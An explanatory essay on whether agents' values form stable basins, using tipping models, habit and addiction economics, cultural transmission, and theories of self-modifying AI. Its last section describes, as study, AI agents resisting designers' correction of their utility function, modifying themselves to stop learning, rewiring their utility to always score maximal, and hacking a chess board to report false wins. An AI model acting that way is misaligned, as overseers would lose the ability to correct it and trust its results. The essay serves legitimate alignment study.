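# Can an agent's values form a stable basin that resists drift and self-modification?

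## What does it mean for values to be stable, and what could move them?

Value stability is the tendency of an agent's values to stay the same, or to return after being disturbed. An agent here is anything that chooses actions according to its preferences, such as a person, a firm, or a program that trades shares. Economists have long studied how tastes change with experience, and which tastes survive when people who hold different ones compete. Researchers in artificial intelligence have a more practical reason to study stability. Developers can train a program towards some goals and away from others, but even goals that are right at first might not last, because the program may keep learning afterwards, will work among other programs, and can sometimes edit its own instructions.

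### Values as a ranking

An agent's values are whatever ranks outcomes for it and so guides its choices. They include what economists call preferences and what engineers call goals. The basic unit is a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y".

A preference function (economists usually say utility function) represents these comparisons with numbers, so that u(X) is greater than u(Y) exactly when the agent prefers X to Y. Only the order of the numbers matters. An agent that gives tea, coffee and water the values 3, 2 and 1 has the same preferences among the drinks as one that gives them 300, 2 and 1. The sizes of the gaps become meaningful only when we also consider the agent's preferences between gambles, such as whether it would rather have coffee for certain or a coin flip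 between tea and water.

A preference function exists only if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it can compare any two outcomes, and transitive, meaning that if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z. People violate both conditions. Someone may be unable to rank the destruction of the pyramids against the extinction of the giant panda. A collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will keep paying a dealer ten cents to swap each stamp for the preferred one, returning to the same stamp every three swaps, until the money runs out. A model that tracks a preference function over time doesn't cover such agents.

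A change in belief can look like a change in values. Someone who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste, even though she cares just as much about her teeth. In a model the philosopher Richard Jeffrey built in 1977, the agent's ranking of fully specified possible worlds stays fixed, while its preferences about everything less specific change with its beliefs. The same year, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that changes in prices and incomes explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising, without any change in underlying preferences.

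The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives good reasons to doubt Stigler and Becker's thesis, which would leave hardly any value change to study if it held in every case. Behaviour shifts with hormones and blood sugar, and self-restraint makes little sense unless a person's motives can change. But the thesis is hard to refute, because one can nearly always find some price or belief that changed. A record of choices alone therefore doesn't settle whether an agent's values changed or only its beliefs about the world.

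Drift is a change in an agent's values that nobody intended, including the agent. Someone who joins the police to help people and ten years later cares mostly about overtime has drifted. A monk who trained himself out of anger has changed just as much, but this isn't drift because he did it on purpose.

### Attractors and basins

Dynamical systems theory studies how quantities change over time according to a rule, including whether they return after a disturbance. A system's state is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment. For an agent's values, the state would be the current preference function or some summary of it. An attractor is a state towards which nearby states move over time, and its basin is the set of all starting points that lead to it.

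*Resilience of dynamical systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) formally defines an attractor as a bounded set of states that the system never leaves once inside, and that the system approaches over time if it starts within some margin around the set. The set can be a single point or a cycle. An agent whose taste for company rises and falls every week could be stable in this sense, provided that it returned to its usual rhythm after a disturbance.

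Ecologists concerned about permanent shifts in lakes and forests often picture a ball on a hilly landscape, where each valley is a basin and its floor is an attractor. This picture misleads in one respect because, unlike a real ball, this one has no momentum, as Meyer (2015) points out in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*. Its speed depends only on the slope under it, so it never coasts over a ridge.

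In this picture, "stable" can mean several things. One is the width of the valley, which sets how far something can displace the values before they fail to return. Another is the strength of the pull back, which sets how fast they return. Krakovská and her co-authors sort more than twenty published measures of resilience roughly along this line. A wide valley can have a weak pull. Width matters most for a single large shock, while pull matters most for a long series of small ones, because the values have to recover between shocks or the displacements add up and carry them over the edge.

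Meyer also distinguishes both properties from resistance, which is how little a given outside event displaces the state in the first place. The factors that protect vegetation from burning differ from those that help it regrow. For values, the parallel would be an agent that is very hard to persuade to change them but never recovers them once persuaded.

A basin's width also depends on direction. A basin can extend indefinitely one way and end abruptly the other, so the distance to the nearest edge is usually more informative than the total size. One commenter on the forum post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* guesses that any basin around human values is very wide along some dimensions and very narrow along others.

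Values can also be neutrally stable, like a ball on a flat table that stays wherever the last nudge left it. They stay put only because nothing pushes them. Control engineers make a similar distinction. In Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, a textbook chapter summary, an equilibrium is stable if states that start near it stay near it, and asymptotically stable only if they also converge to it. As long as nothing disturbs them, an agent with neutrally stable values looks exactly like one whose values sit at the bottom of a deep valley. But on the flat table small random nudges accumulate, so a long enough run of them can take the values almost anywhere.

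### An illustration with two attractors

Let a single number v stand for an agent's values, and let it change at the rate

dv/dt = v − v³ + p

where p is a push from outside. To have something in mind, suppose that v measures how far the agent prefers candour to profit, with candour at the positive end. The equation models no real system here. Its merit is that it is about the shortest one with two attractors, which is also why Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues (2021), in *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements*, use the same form as the building block for their study of abrupt shifts.

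Without a push, v stays constant only at −1, 0 and +1. A value slightly above 0 rises to +1 and a value slightly below 0 falls to −1, so +1 and −1 are attractors and 0 is the boundary between their basins. The basin of +1 is infinitely wide because it contains every positive number, but a sudden drop of slightly more than 1 moves v from +1 into the basin of −1.

If v starts at +1 under a steady push of −0.2, it falls to about 0.88 and stops, because the pull back up there (0.88 − 0.88³ ≈ 0.2) cancels the push. When the push ends, v returns to +1.

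But the agent is in a weaker position while the push lasts. The boundary has moved up from 0 to about 0.21, and the gap between it and the agent has shrunk from 1 to about 0.67. Small extra disturbances also die away more slowly, at a rate of about 1.3 per unit of time instead of 2. Ecologists call this critical slowing down, and some have proposed it as an early warning that a system is close to a sudden shift.

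A push of −0.4 is only twice as strong, but it causes tipping, meaning that v moves into a different basin and stays there after the push ends. The pull back towards +1 has a maximum, which *Hysteresis bifurcation and application to delayed Fitzhugh-Nagumo neural systems* (2020) finds for the same curve by setting the slope of v − v³ to zero. The pull peaks at v = 1/√3 (about 0.58), where it equals 2√3/9 (about 0.385). A push of −0.4 is stronger than this maximum, so it overcomes the pull everywhere in the basin, and v slides past 0 and settles near −1.16. When the push ends, v moves to −1.

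Suppose another agent was never pushed. Both agents now follow the same rule with p = 0, but one sits at −1 and the other at +1 because their pasts differ. This is what history dependence means. Removing the push does not bring the first agent back. Someone would have to push it the other way, by more than 0.385 and for long enough. In some systems, that reverse push is impossible. Meyer gives the example of a lake turned murky by phosphorus, which would clear only if the inflow of phosphorus fell below zero.

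How long the push lasts matters too. With a push of −0.4, v takes about 17 units of time to fall from +1 to 0, and it spends most of that time near 0.58, where the push barely exceeds the pull. With a push of −0.8, the same change takes about 1.9 units. If the push stops before v reaches 0, v returns to +1.

Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, derived this trade-off between the size and duration of a push for a general class of tipping systems. When a push exceeds the limit only slightly, the longest safe duration is inversely proportional to the square root of the excess, so quadrupling the excess halves the time. For larger excesses it falls faster, in some cases in inverse proportion to the excess itself. The range of safe disturbances is therefore considerably smaller than the older square-root rule implied, because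 some large, brief disturbances that the rule classed as safe are not.

The equation can be extended to dv/dt = k(v − v³) + p, where k is zero or positive. For every positive k, the attractors and the boundary stay where they were, so the basin is as wide as before. But the largest steady push the agent can withstand is now 0.385 times k. An agent with k = 10 withstands a steady push of up to 3.85, while an agent with k = 0.1 tips at 0.0385. At k = 0 the landscape is flat, so a push of −0.2 that lasts five units of time moves v from 1 to 0, where it stays. Without a push, all three agents would remain at +1, so an observer could tell them apart only if something disturbed them.

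The equation is symmetrical, so it gives no reason to consider +1 the better end. An agent that has settled on profit above all else is exactly as stable as one that has settled on candour. Stable values aren't necessarily good, and when they are bad, a deep basin is harmful because it makes them harder to change.

The forum post on human values grew out of this worry and answers AI researcher Paul Christiano's claim that corrigibility (a disposition to accept and assist correction by one's overseers) has a broad basin of attraction. A commenter describes a stable state that nobody would want, in which a machine fits every human with a device that makes them ask for paperclips and then does whatever humans say. The state is stable because no one ever corrects the machine. The commenter concedes that this machine probably started outside the basin Christiano had in mind. The harder case is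 a series of steps that each seem reasonable to the people of the time but lead to an outcome their ancestors would have found appalling.

### Learning, competition and self-modification

Learning changes a single agent's values through experience. A person who makes a habit of something, for example, often comes to like it more. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn in stages. Pretraining adjusts a network's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection. Fine-tuning then trains the network on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of helpful answers. It adjusts the same weights that pretraining set, so training for one purpose can have other effects too.

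Developers increasingly use this later stage to make models more capable, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. A model's values may therefore be exposed to a lot of training that has nothing to do with them.

Competition can change the mix of values in a population without changing any agent. If traders who love risk go bankrupt more often than cautious ones, the trading floor grows more cautious even though no trader's preferences have changed. The mix shifts according to material payoff, the earnings or offspring that determine which types spread. Economists who study this look for evolutionarily stable preferences, whose holders, once common, earn more than rare newcomers with any other preferences.

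An agent self-modifies when it changes its own goals, decision rule, instructions or code. Its present values influence which changes it makes. This could strengthen its tendency to return to those values after drifting, since an agent that wants something has a reason to keep wanting it. It could also compound a mistake, if an agent with slightly wrong values replaces them with slightly worse ones.

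Language models already do a modest version of this. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had models rewrite their own prompts, the text that instructs them, in nine runs per model and 54 in all. It then compared which families of value words appeared in the final prompts, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Pairs of runs from the same model averaged 0.587, and pairs from different models averaged 0.476. Each model therefore leaned only slightly towards its own endpoint.

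*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports a related pattern in conversations that a model holds with itself. The conversations start in a region common to all the models, then each moves towards a region typical of its model. The study calls these regions "attractor-like basins". "Attractor-like" is a sensible hedge, because different models would also end in different places if each had only one attractor, and then the endpoint would not depend on the conversation's history. A cluster of endpoints also doesn't show how wide a basin is. To learn that, an experimenter has to disturb a conversation partway through and see whether it returns to its earlier course.

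## Can preferences shaped by experience settle, and can they tip?

Economists disagree about whether experience changes people's preferences at all. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which don't change from year to year and are the same for everyone. In their view, only prices and incomes vary.

Music is an awkward case for this view, because people who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker answer that the listener really wants what they call music appreciation, which she produces from her time and the skill she has built up by listening. An experienced listener gets more appreciation out of an hour, so she needs less time for each unit and consumes more of it. Heroin works the other way round. Past use lowers the euphoria that a dose produces, so a user needs more heroin for the same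 euphoria, and one who won't give up much euphoria takes larger doses. Stigler and Becker explain custom in a similar way, arguing that old people keep to old ways because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove this thesis directly, and they defend it by how much it explains. The claim that tastes are alike across people looks weaker than the claim that they stay stable over time. A 2014 field experiment that borrowed their title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, randomly changed participants' opportunities and measured their attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. It found considerable differences between people at any one time.

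This dispute matters less for stability than it seems to, though. Whether listening changed the woman's taste or only her skill, she now chooses the concert over the film, and with a different past she would have chosen the film. Her ranking of the options depends on the taste or skill that her earlier choices built up, and either one can level off or keep growing.

### Habits that settle

Models of habit formation make the dependence on past choices explicit. Pollak (1970), in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions*, and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker a year later were among the economists who started this literature. In the simplest version, today's consumption is a fixed amount plus a fraction of yesterday's:

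c(next) = a + b × c

Suppose c is the number of cups of coffee someone drinks per day, with a = 1 and b = 0.5. If she starts at 0, she drinks 1 cup, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. If she starts at 6, she drinks 4, then 3, then 2.5, and also approaches 2. Each day halves her distance from 2, so she drifts back toward 2 cups after a week of exam stress or a week without coffee.

Now let a = −1 and b = 1.5. Two cups is still a resting point, since −1 + 1.5 × 2 = 2. But someone who starts at 2.2 goes to 2.3 and then 2.45, while someone who starts at 1.8 goes to 1.7, then 1.55, and eventually zero. Consumption moves away from two cups because b is now greater than 1, which means each extra cup today adds more than one tomorrow.

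Even if a person's habits settle under every set of prices, there may be no single preference ranking that explains all the choices she settles on. Von Weizsäcker conjectured that a person's long-run choices, after habits have adjusted to each set of prices, would look like those of someone with an unchanging "long-run utility function". Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* gives a counterexample and shows that such a function exists only under special conditions. Waiting for an agent's habits to settle may therefore not reveal a single set of "true" values.

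### The rational addict

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, asked what happens when the person sees the habit coming and plans for it. Their consumer has a stock S of "consumption capital", which stands for the lingering effects of past use. In its basic form it changes at the rate

dS/dt = c − δS

where c is current consumption and δ is the share of the stock that wears off per unit of time. The stock is steady when c = δS, so that new use exactly replaces what wears off. The person's enjoyment at each moment depends on c, on S and on everything else she buys. She chooses a whole path of consumption to maximise her enjoyment over time, and she discounts the future at a rate σ.

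A larger stock has two opposing effects on someone who uses a harmful good. It makes the next dose more attractive, by an amount k per unit of stock. But each extra unit of stock also does more damage than the last (the damage steepens at a rate s), so the full price of a dose, including future harm, rises with the stock. Becker and Murphy show that past use raises present use only if

(σ + 2δ) × k > s

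They call this adjacent complementarity and define a potentially addictive good as one that shows it. The discount rate appears because an impatient person gives little weight to future harm, and the decay rate appears because harm that wears off quickly does less damage overall.

This condition makes a good habit-forming, but a habit can still settle. For the steady state to be unstable, the left side must also overcome the ordinary satiation that sets in as a person consumes more at one time. If satiation has strength g, the condition becomes

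(σ + 2δ) × k > s + δ(σ + δ) × g

The table uses invented numbers (k = 0.25, s = 0.07, g = 1 and δ = 0.1) and varies only the person's impatience.

| Discount rate σ | Pull of past use, (σ + 2δ)k | Needed for a habit | Needed for instability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.07 | 0.085 | Past use reduces present use |
| 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.07 | 0.09 | A habit that settles |
| 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.07 | 0.11 | A habit that runs away from its steady state |

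Someone who starts slightly below an unstable steady state cuts down until she abstains, while someone who starts slightly above it uses more and more. In Becker and Murphy's fuller version, the effect of past use weakens as the stock grows, so consumption stops rising at a second, stable steady state with heavy use. Few people then remain light users for long. Becker and Murphy cite cigarettes and cocaine, which most people use either heavily or not at all. Alcohol consumption has a smoother distribution, presumably because many people don't find it addictive.

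A temporary event can therefore have a permanent effect. Becker and Murphy give the example of a soldier who uses heroin under the stress of the Vietnam War. If he builds up enough stock before he goes home, he stays addicted after the stress has ended, although he would have abstained if he had never gone. Most addicted veterans stopped when they returned, but many didn't. Two people with the same underlying tastes, wealth and prices can end up with different degrees of addiction. This is the history dependence of the two-valley landscape, and it could arise in trained models too. *Rational Addictive Behavior under Uncertainty* (Yang and Zhang, 2014) adds a continuous stream of random shocks to the model, including sobering episodes that discourage use and stresses that encourage it.

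In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy studied yearly cigarette sales per head in US states from 1955 to 1985. A permanent price rise of 10 percent reduced consumption by 4 percent in the short run and 7.5 percent in the long run. We would expect this gap if a stock of past use adjusts slowly. But a habit that always settles would produce the same gap, so it isn't evidence of a threshold, and state totals can't show what happens to individual smokers near one.

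The word "rational" has attracted the most criticism. Many addicts want to quit and pay for help, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are carrying out one consistent plan. A related objection is that real addicts are miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be unhappier still without the drug. This reply answers the objection about misery better than the one about wanting to quit.

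The dividing line between settling and tipping doesn't depend on foresight, so someone who plans ahead and someone who acts on impulse can both tip. For someone who ignores the future completely, the condition for instability reduces to k/g > δ, which means an extra unit of stock must raise consumption by more than the part of that unit that wears off.

### A worked example

Consider a runner whose habit has a strength S between 0 and 1, and who runs on a share f(S) of mornings. Next month's habit is half the old habit plus half of what she did this month:

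S(next) = 0.5S + 0.5f(S), where f(S) = S²/(S² + (1 − S)²)

The function f exaggerates whatever habit she has. At S = 0.4 she runs on only 31 percent of mornings, so the habit falls to about 0.35, then to 0.29, 0.22 and 0.15 over the following months, and continues toward zero. At S = 0.6 she runs on 69 percent of mornings, so the habit rises to about 0.65 and eventually approaches 1. At exactly 0.5 the habit does not change. The boundary between the two basins is therefore 0.5, and near it her distance from 0.5 grows by a factor of about 1.5 each month.

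Suppose she is at 0.4 when a friend moves in next door and takes her out so often that her habit jumps to 0.55. The friend moves away at once, but the habit keeps growing, to 0.57, 0.61 and then 0.66. If an injury now lowers it by 0.15, as much as the friend raised it, she drops to 0.51 and starts climbing again. The friend's effect would have been easy to undo in the first month, but by the fourth, undoing it takes a bigger shock than the one that caused it.

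If the feedback is weak enough, the boundary disappears. Suppose a fraction w of her running depends on habit, as before, while the rest follows a fixed schedule of every other morning. The share of mornings she runs becomes 0.5(1 − w) + w × f(S), and near 0.5 each month multiplies her distance from 0.5 by 0.5 + w. If w = 0.4, the multiplier is 0.9, so a habit of 0.4 rises to about 0.41 after one month and gradually returns to 0.5. She returns to 0.5 from every starting point as long as w is below one half. Above one half, 0.5 becomes a boundary again, and where she ends up depends on her past.

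### Parents who pass on their own tastes

People shape their own tastes, but as children they also take tastes from others, and this can stabilise a population even though the values of individual families keep changing. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, assume that parents have "imperfect empathy", meaning that they care about their children but judge their children's lives by their own preferences. For example, a thrifty mother is unhappy about her son's spending even if he enjoys it.

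Let q be the share of thrifty people, with spenders making up the rest. Each parent has one child. A thrifty parent succeeds in passing on thrift directly with probability τₐ, and a spender passes on spending with probability τ_b. A child whom the parent fails to persuade copies a random adult. The child of a thrifty parent thus becomes thrifty with probability τₐ + (1 − τₐ)q, and the child of a spender with probability (1 − τ_b)q. Weighting these by the number of parents of each kind and subtracting the old share gives the change in one generation:

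change in q = q(1 − q)(τₐ − τ_b)

If the two probabilities are fixed, the group with the higher one eventually takes over completely. But parents choose how hard to try. A thrifty parent's effort matters only if the child would otherwise have copied a spender, which happens with probability 1 − q. If thrifty parents lose Dₐ from having a child who spends, and effort costs τ²/2, the best choice is τₐ = (1 − q)Dₐ. Spenders similarly choose τ_b = qD_b. Minorities try harder because the rest of society won't do the job for them. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, give the result of substituting these choices. The shares stop changing at

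q* = Dₐ/(Dₐ + D_b)

With Dₐ = 0.6 and D_b = 0.2, the population settles at 75 percent thrifty. When 90 percent are thrifty, thrifty parents pass on their trait directly with probability 0.06 and spenders with probability 0.18, so the thrifty share falls. When 50 percent are thrifty, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10, so the share rises. The basin of the 75 percent mixture includes every starting share except 0 and 100 percent.

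This mixture is stable because parents are intolerant, in the sense that they mind losing their children to the other group. The group that minds more ends up larger. If neither group minded, parents would make no effort to pass on their trait, and the shares would not return after a disturbance. Families still change type while the shares stay constant. At the resting point in the example, both kinds of parent pass on their own trait directly with probability 0.15. About 64 percent of spenders' children become thrifty, and about 21 percent of thrifty parents' children become spenders. Because there are three times as many thrifty parents, equal numbers of children switch each way.

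The result depends on how children learn. In Bisin and Verdier's "it takes a village" variant, direct teaching works only when the child also meets a role model who agrees with the parent, so being in the majority helps a parent teach. With the same two numbers, the stable mixture at 75 percent disappears and a boundary appears at 25 percent thrifty. A population that starts above the boundary ends up entirely thrifty, and one that starts below it ends up entirely spending. If children instead blend the values they see around them, the population converges on one shared value in between.

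Changing what parents want matters just as much. In a companion article, Bisin and Verdier (2001) find that the mixture collapses to a single preference when parents have perfect empathy, meaning they judge the child's life by the child's own preferences. *Intergenerational transmission of preferences* (Bulte and Horan, 2011) also finds that perfect empathy leads to uniformity, with history and expectations together determining which preference prevails.

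A stable mixture can also be unpleasant. Bisin and Verdier's review describes a model by Wu and Zhang of a population with a left, a right and a centre. If people at each extreme mind the opposite extreme at least twice as much as the centre, they work so hard to pass their views on to their children that the centre dies out.

Real populations often stay mixed. Bisin and Verdier, in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, cite pervasive evidence that ethnic and religious traits persist across generations. But this persistence largely motivated the theory, so it is a weak test of it. Evidence that parents in a group try less hard to pass on their traits as the group grows would be a better test.

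### Institutions and the company people keep

Parents and habits operate within wider rules about who works with whom, what is rewarded and who teaches the young. Bowles (1998) argues in *Endogenous Preferences* that markets and other institutions change what people want through these rules. Institutions affect how a choice looks to the person making it, whether an activity is rewarding in itself, and which norms benefit those who follow them. Daily tasks also shape preferences, and institutions such as schools expose children to new role models. Bowles compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, which is mostly unintentional. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, by contrast, people choose the worldviews by which they judge their experiences.

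In one experiment he reports, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five play a game in which each person could contribute to a common pot. In the standard version, keeping one's money always paid best. In the modified version, payoffs were randomly reassigned, which made contributing the maximum the best selfish choice. Half the participants in each version could talk before each round. After eight rounds, every group played seven more rounds of the standard game. Among those who had been allowed to talk, people who had started with the modified game contributed significantly less than people who had played the standard game throughout. The people who had started with the modified game also gave less weight to fairness in questionnaires.

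Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that the selfish choice in the modified game was also the fair one, so its players got no practice in being fair. The comparison is clean because everybody faced the same incentives in the last seven rounds and only their earlier experience differed. But the difference appeared among the participants who could talk, and seven rounds can't show whether it would have faded by the next week. In terms of the runner's example, we don't know whether the game pushed people over a boundary or only some way up the slope.

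Studies of working life cover longer periods. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when many firms were redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics. However, they still had those jobs, so the study doesn't show whether the changes would last after the jobs ended. Bowles says that we don't know how long such traits last once the environment that produced them is gone, and he concedes that little of his evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic. Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, later found in an experiment that anonymity and market competition made people less concerned for others. This supports the direction of Bowles's argument but doesn't settle how long the effect lasts.

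In another model by Bowles, people copy traits partly because they are beneficial and partly because they are common. A less beneficial trait can survive if enough people copy it out of conformity. Suppose its disadvantage grows as it spreads. The mix of traits at which this disadvantage balances the pull of conformity is stable if the disadvantage grows faster. If the pull of conformity grows faster, that mix is a tipping point, and the population moves away from it toward one trait or the other.

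Bowles suspects that trust works the second way. People who trust each other can leave contracts vague, and vague contracts give them reason to be trustworthy. Without trust, they write detailed contracts, which leave little need for it. The Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean enforced deals through their community, while their Genoese rivals developed third-party enforcement. Bowles suggests that an outside event could tip a society from one combination of trust and contracts to the other, and that this might explain why norms sometimes change quickly when markets arrive.

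### When values settle

In all these models, whether values return after a small disturbance depends on m, the fraction of their distance from the resting point that remains after one round of feedback. If m is between 0 and 1, the disturbance dies away, and if m is greater than 1, it grows. The coffee drinker who settles has m = 0.5, and the runner near her boundary has m = 1.5. The mixture of thrifty and spending families has m = 0.85, because the efforts of whichever group has shrunk close 15 percent of the gap each generation.

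For m to stay below 1, an opposing force has to grow faster than the feedback as values move away from equilibrium. In addiction, that force is satiation and mounting harm. Among families, it is the minority's extra effort, and in Bowles's model, it is the falling earnings of a trait that spreads too far. Strong reinforcement alone doesn't make values unstable, and a weak opposing force is enough when reinforcement is weak.

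A value of m below 1 at the resting point guarantees a return only from nearby. For the runner, m is 0.5 when her habit is close to either 0 or 1, so the habit looks secure at both ends, but a large enough shock still moves it to the other end. To guarantee a return from anywhere, m has to stay below 1 across the whole range, as it does for the runner when less than half of her running depends on habit.

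A short period of observation can easily miss the difference. In the village variant, m is about 1.03 at the boundary, so a small gap between a population and the boundary takes about 25 generations to double. Someone who watched the population for only a century would probably call it stable.

Speed also matters when m is below 1, because the resting point depends on prices, laws and neighbours, which change too. Day (1986), in *A note on endogenous preferences and adaptive economizing*, says economists could safely leave the effects of experience to psychologists if adjustment were fast enough and long-run demand behaved like the choices of an agent with fixed tastes. Coffee habits may adjust fast enough. The mixture of thrifty and spending families takes more than four generations to recover from half of a disturbance, and by then the banks, schools and wages that determined Dₐ and D_b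 have probably changed.

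## Would an agent that can rewrite its own values choose to keep them?

The coffee drinker and the runner change through what they do, and children change by copying other people. Even the rational addict, who foresees how her tastes will change, can influence them only through what she consumes. An agent that can edit its own code could pick its next set of values directly. Whether it would keep its current values depends mostly on which values it uses to compare the options.

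### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its goals from change. Such a system chooses actions by their consequences, and changing its goals would alter everything it does afterwards. Its future self would work towards the new goals instead, which is usually a bad result by the standard of its present goals.

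In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk transcript, Omohundro (2009) describes an agent that loves books. A random fault or an arsonist's suggestion might give it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it now wants, so it has a strong reason to guard against the change.

The same reasoning applies when somebody offers the agent a better goal. In an example from *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, not by how noble the goal is, so it almost always keeps the paperclip goal.

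Omohundro expects such agents to edit themselves, because a faster algorithm helps with nearly any goal for the rest of the agent's existence. The agent also has reason to spell out exactly what its goals are, so that an edit doesn't damage them by accident. He doubts that designers could prevent the editing, since an agent with a built-in aversion to changing its own code could build a second agent to run the improved version.

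He allows some exceptions. A strange utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent might also change its goals to influence others, for example by acquiring a taste for revenge to deter attackers. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests that it might make itself always honour contracts for the same reason.

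### Three ways to judge a changed future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it fails for some agents. In their model, every action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of any utility function for the agent to use from then on. Each utility function scores every step between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores, discounting each later step by another factor of γ (a number below 1).

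Their three kinds of agent differ in how they work out this sum:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it now plans, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts what its modified self would really do.

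Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that plays by typing its moves. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. As an example with invented numbers, suppose γ is 0.9 and good play gives the program an average utility of 0.5 per move. After the change, every move would have the same utility, so suppose the program would play at random and average 0.1 per move by the original utility function.

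| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent gets 1 per move forever, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. No plan can score higher, so switching to the always-satisfied utility function is optimal for any hedonistic agent, as Everitt and colleagues prove. Afterwards, the agent has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving so that its satisfaction continues.

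For the ignorant agent, two plans that differ only in a self-modification provably have exactly the same value. The agent therefore has no incentive to change itself, but nothing prevents it from doing so by accident. Similarly, a robot that leaves its own body out of its predictions might accidentally damage its circuits.

The realistic agent earns 0.5 on the current move, before the change takes effect, and only 0.1 on each move after that. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of itself that it creates will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof applies the same argument at each step. If the agent were about to adopt a successor that would do worse in some possible situation, it could score higher by making the same move in the world but keeping its present way of choosing. Adopting the successor would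 therefore not be optimal, which contradicts the assumption that the agent acts optimally.

The agent may still rewrite itself in ways that don't lower its performance, such as making the same decisions with faster code. Bill Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one optimal plan involves no self-modification, but that is also true for the ignorant agent, so his result offers little protection. The new theorem covers every optimal plan, so it holds whichever one the agent chooses.

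Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects and judges them by its current utility function. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and it doesn't cover changes that someone else makes. The chess program could also leave its utility function alone and hack the board to make it report false wins. Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal as winning games in the world, not as a large number in the register that counts wins.

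A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function if they gave it the wrong one. If it learns by replacing its utility function with better versions, it has reason to modify itself to stop learning. One way to avoid this is to give it a single fixed goal, such as doing what people want, and let it treat what people want as a fact to discover. Learning then changes its beliefs about what people want without changing its goal.

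According to the theorem, a realistic agent will not choose to change its values, but it also has no tendency to return to them if something else changes them. A realistic agent that loves books will refuse to become a book burner. If a fault makes it one anyway, it will protect its new goal just as carefully. In terms of the ball and the landscape, the ground is flat, because every utility function is a resting point and a ball pushed to a new place stays there.

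### People who choose their worldview

Economists have studied a case between the hedonist and the realist. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Douglas Bernheim, Luca Braghieri, Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and David Zuckerman model people who choose the worldview by which they will judge their lives. A person considers how she would live under each worldview, then scores that life partly by her current worldview and partly by the one she would adopt. How much weight she gives the new worldview depends on a trait the economists call mindset flexibility.

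Take a lawyer who is thinking of entering a convent. If she keeps her values and her career, her life scores 10. If she becomes a nun, her present values give that life a 6, because they prize ambition, but the values she would have as a nun give it a 20. With a weight w on the new values, conversion scores

(1 − w) × 6 + w × 20 = 6 + 14w

This exceeds 10 when w is above 2/7, or about 0.29. She would convert if w were 0.4 and stay a lawyer if w were 0.2.

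At w = 0, she foresees the nun's life and judges it entirely by her present values, as Everitt's realistic agent would. At w = 1, she judges it entirely by the values she would have as a nun, as the hedonistic agent would. (Everitt's hedonist also fails to predict how its behaviour will change, but Everitt and colleagues note that their result holds for a version that predicts this correctly.) The ignorant agent isn't on this scale because its error is in predicting its behaviour. It would expect to go on practising law after the conversion, and so would score both options at 10.

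The threshold of 2/7 depends on how highly the new life scores under the new values. If it scored 100, she would convert at any w above about 0.04. If there is no limit on how highly a life can score under its own worldview, even a small positive w makes some change attractive. An agent with a positive w will therefore keep its values only if the set of available worldviews is limited, or at least their scores are.

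Comparing the scores is also a problem, because the theory needs a common scale for different worldviews, on which 20 means the same amount of satisfaction to the lawyer and the nun. Multiplying every number in the nun's utility function by ten wouldn't change her preferences, but it would turn her 20 into 200, which could change the lawyer's decision. Only an agent with w = 0 avoids this comparison, because it uses one utility function throughout.

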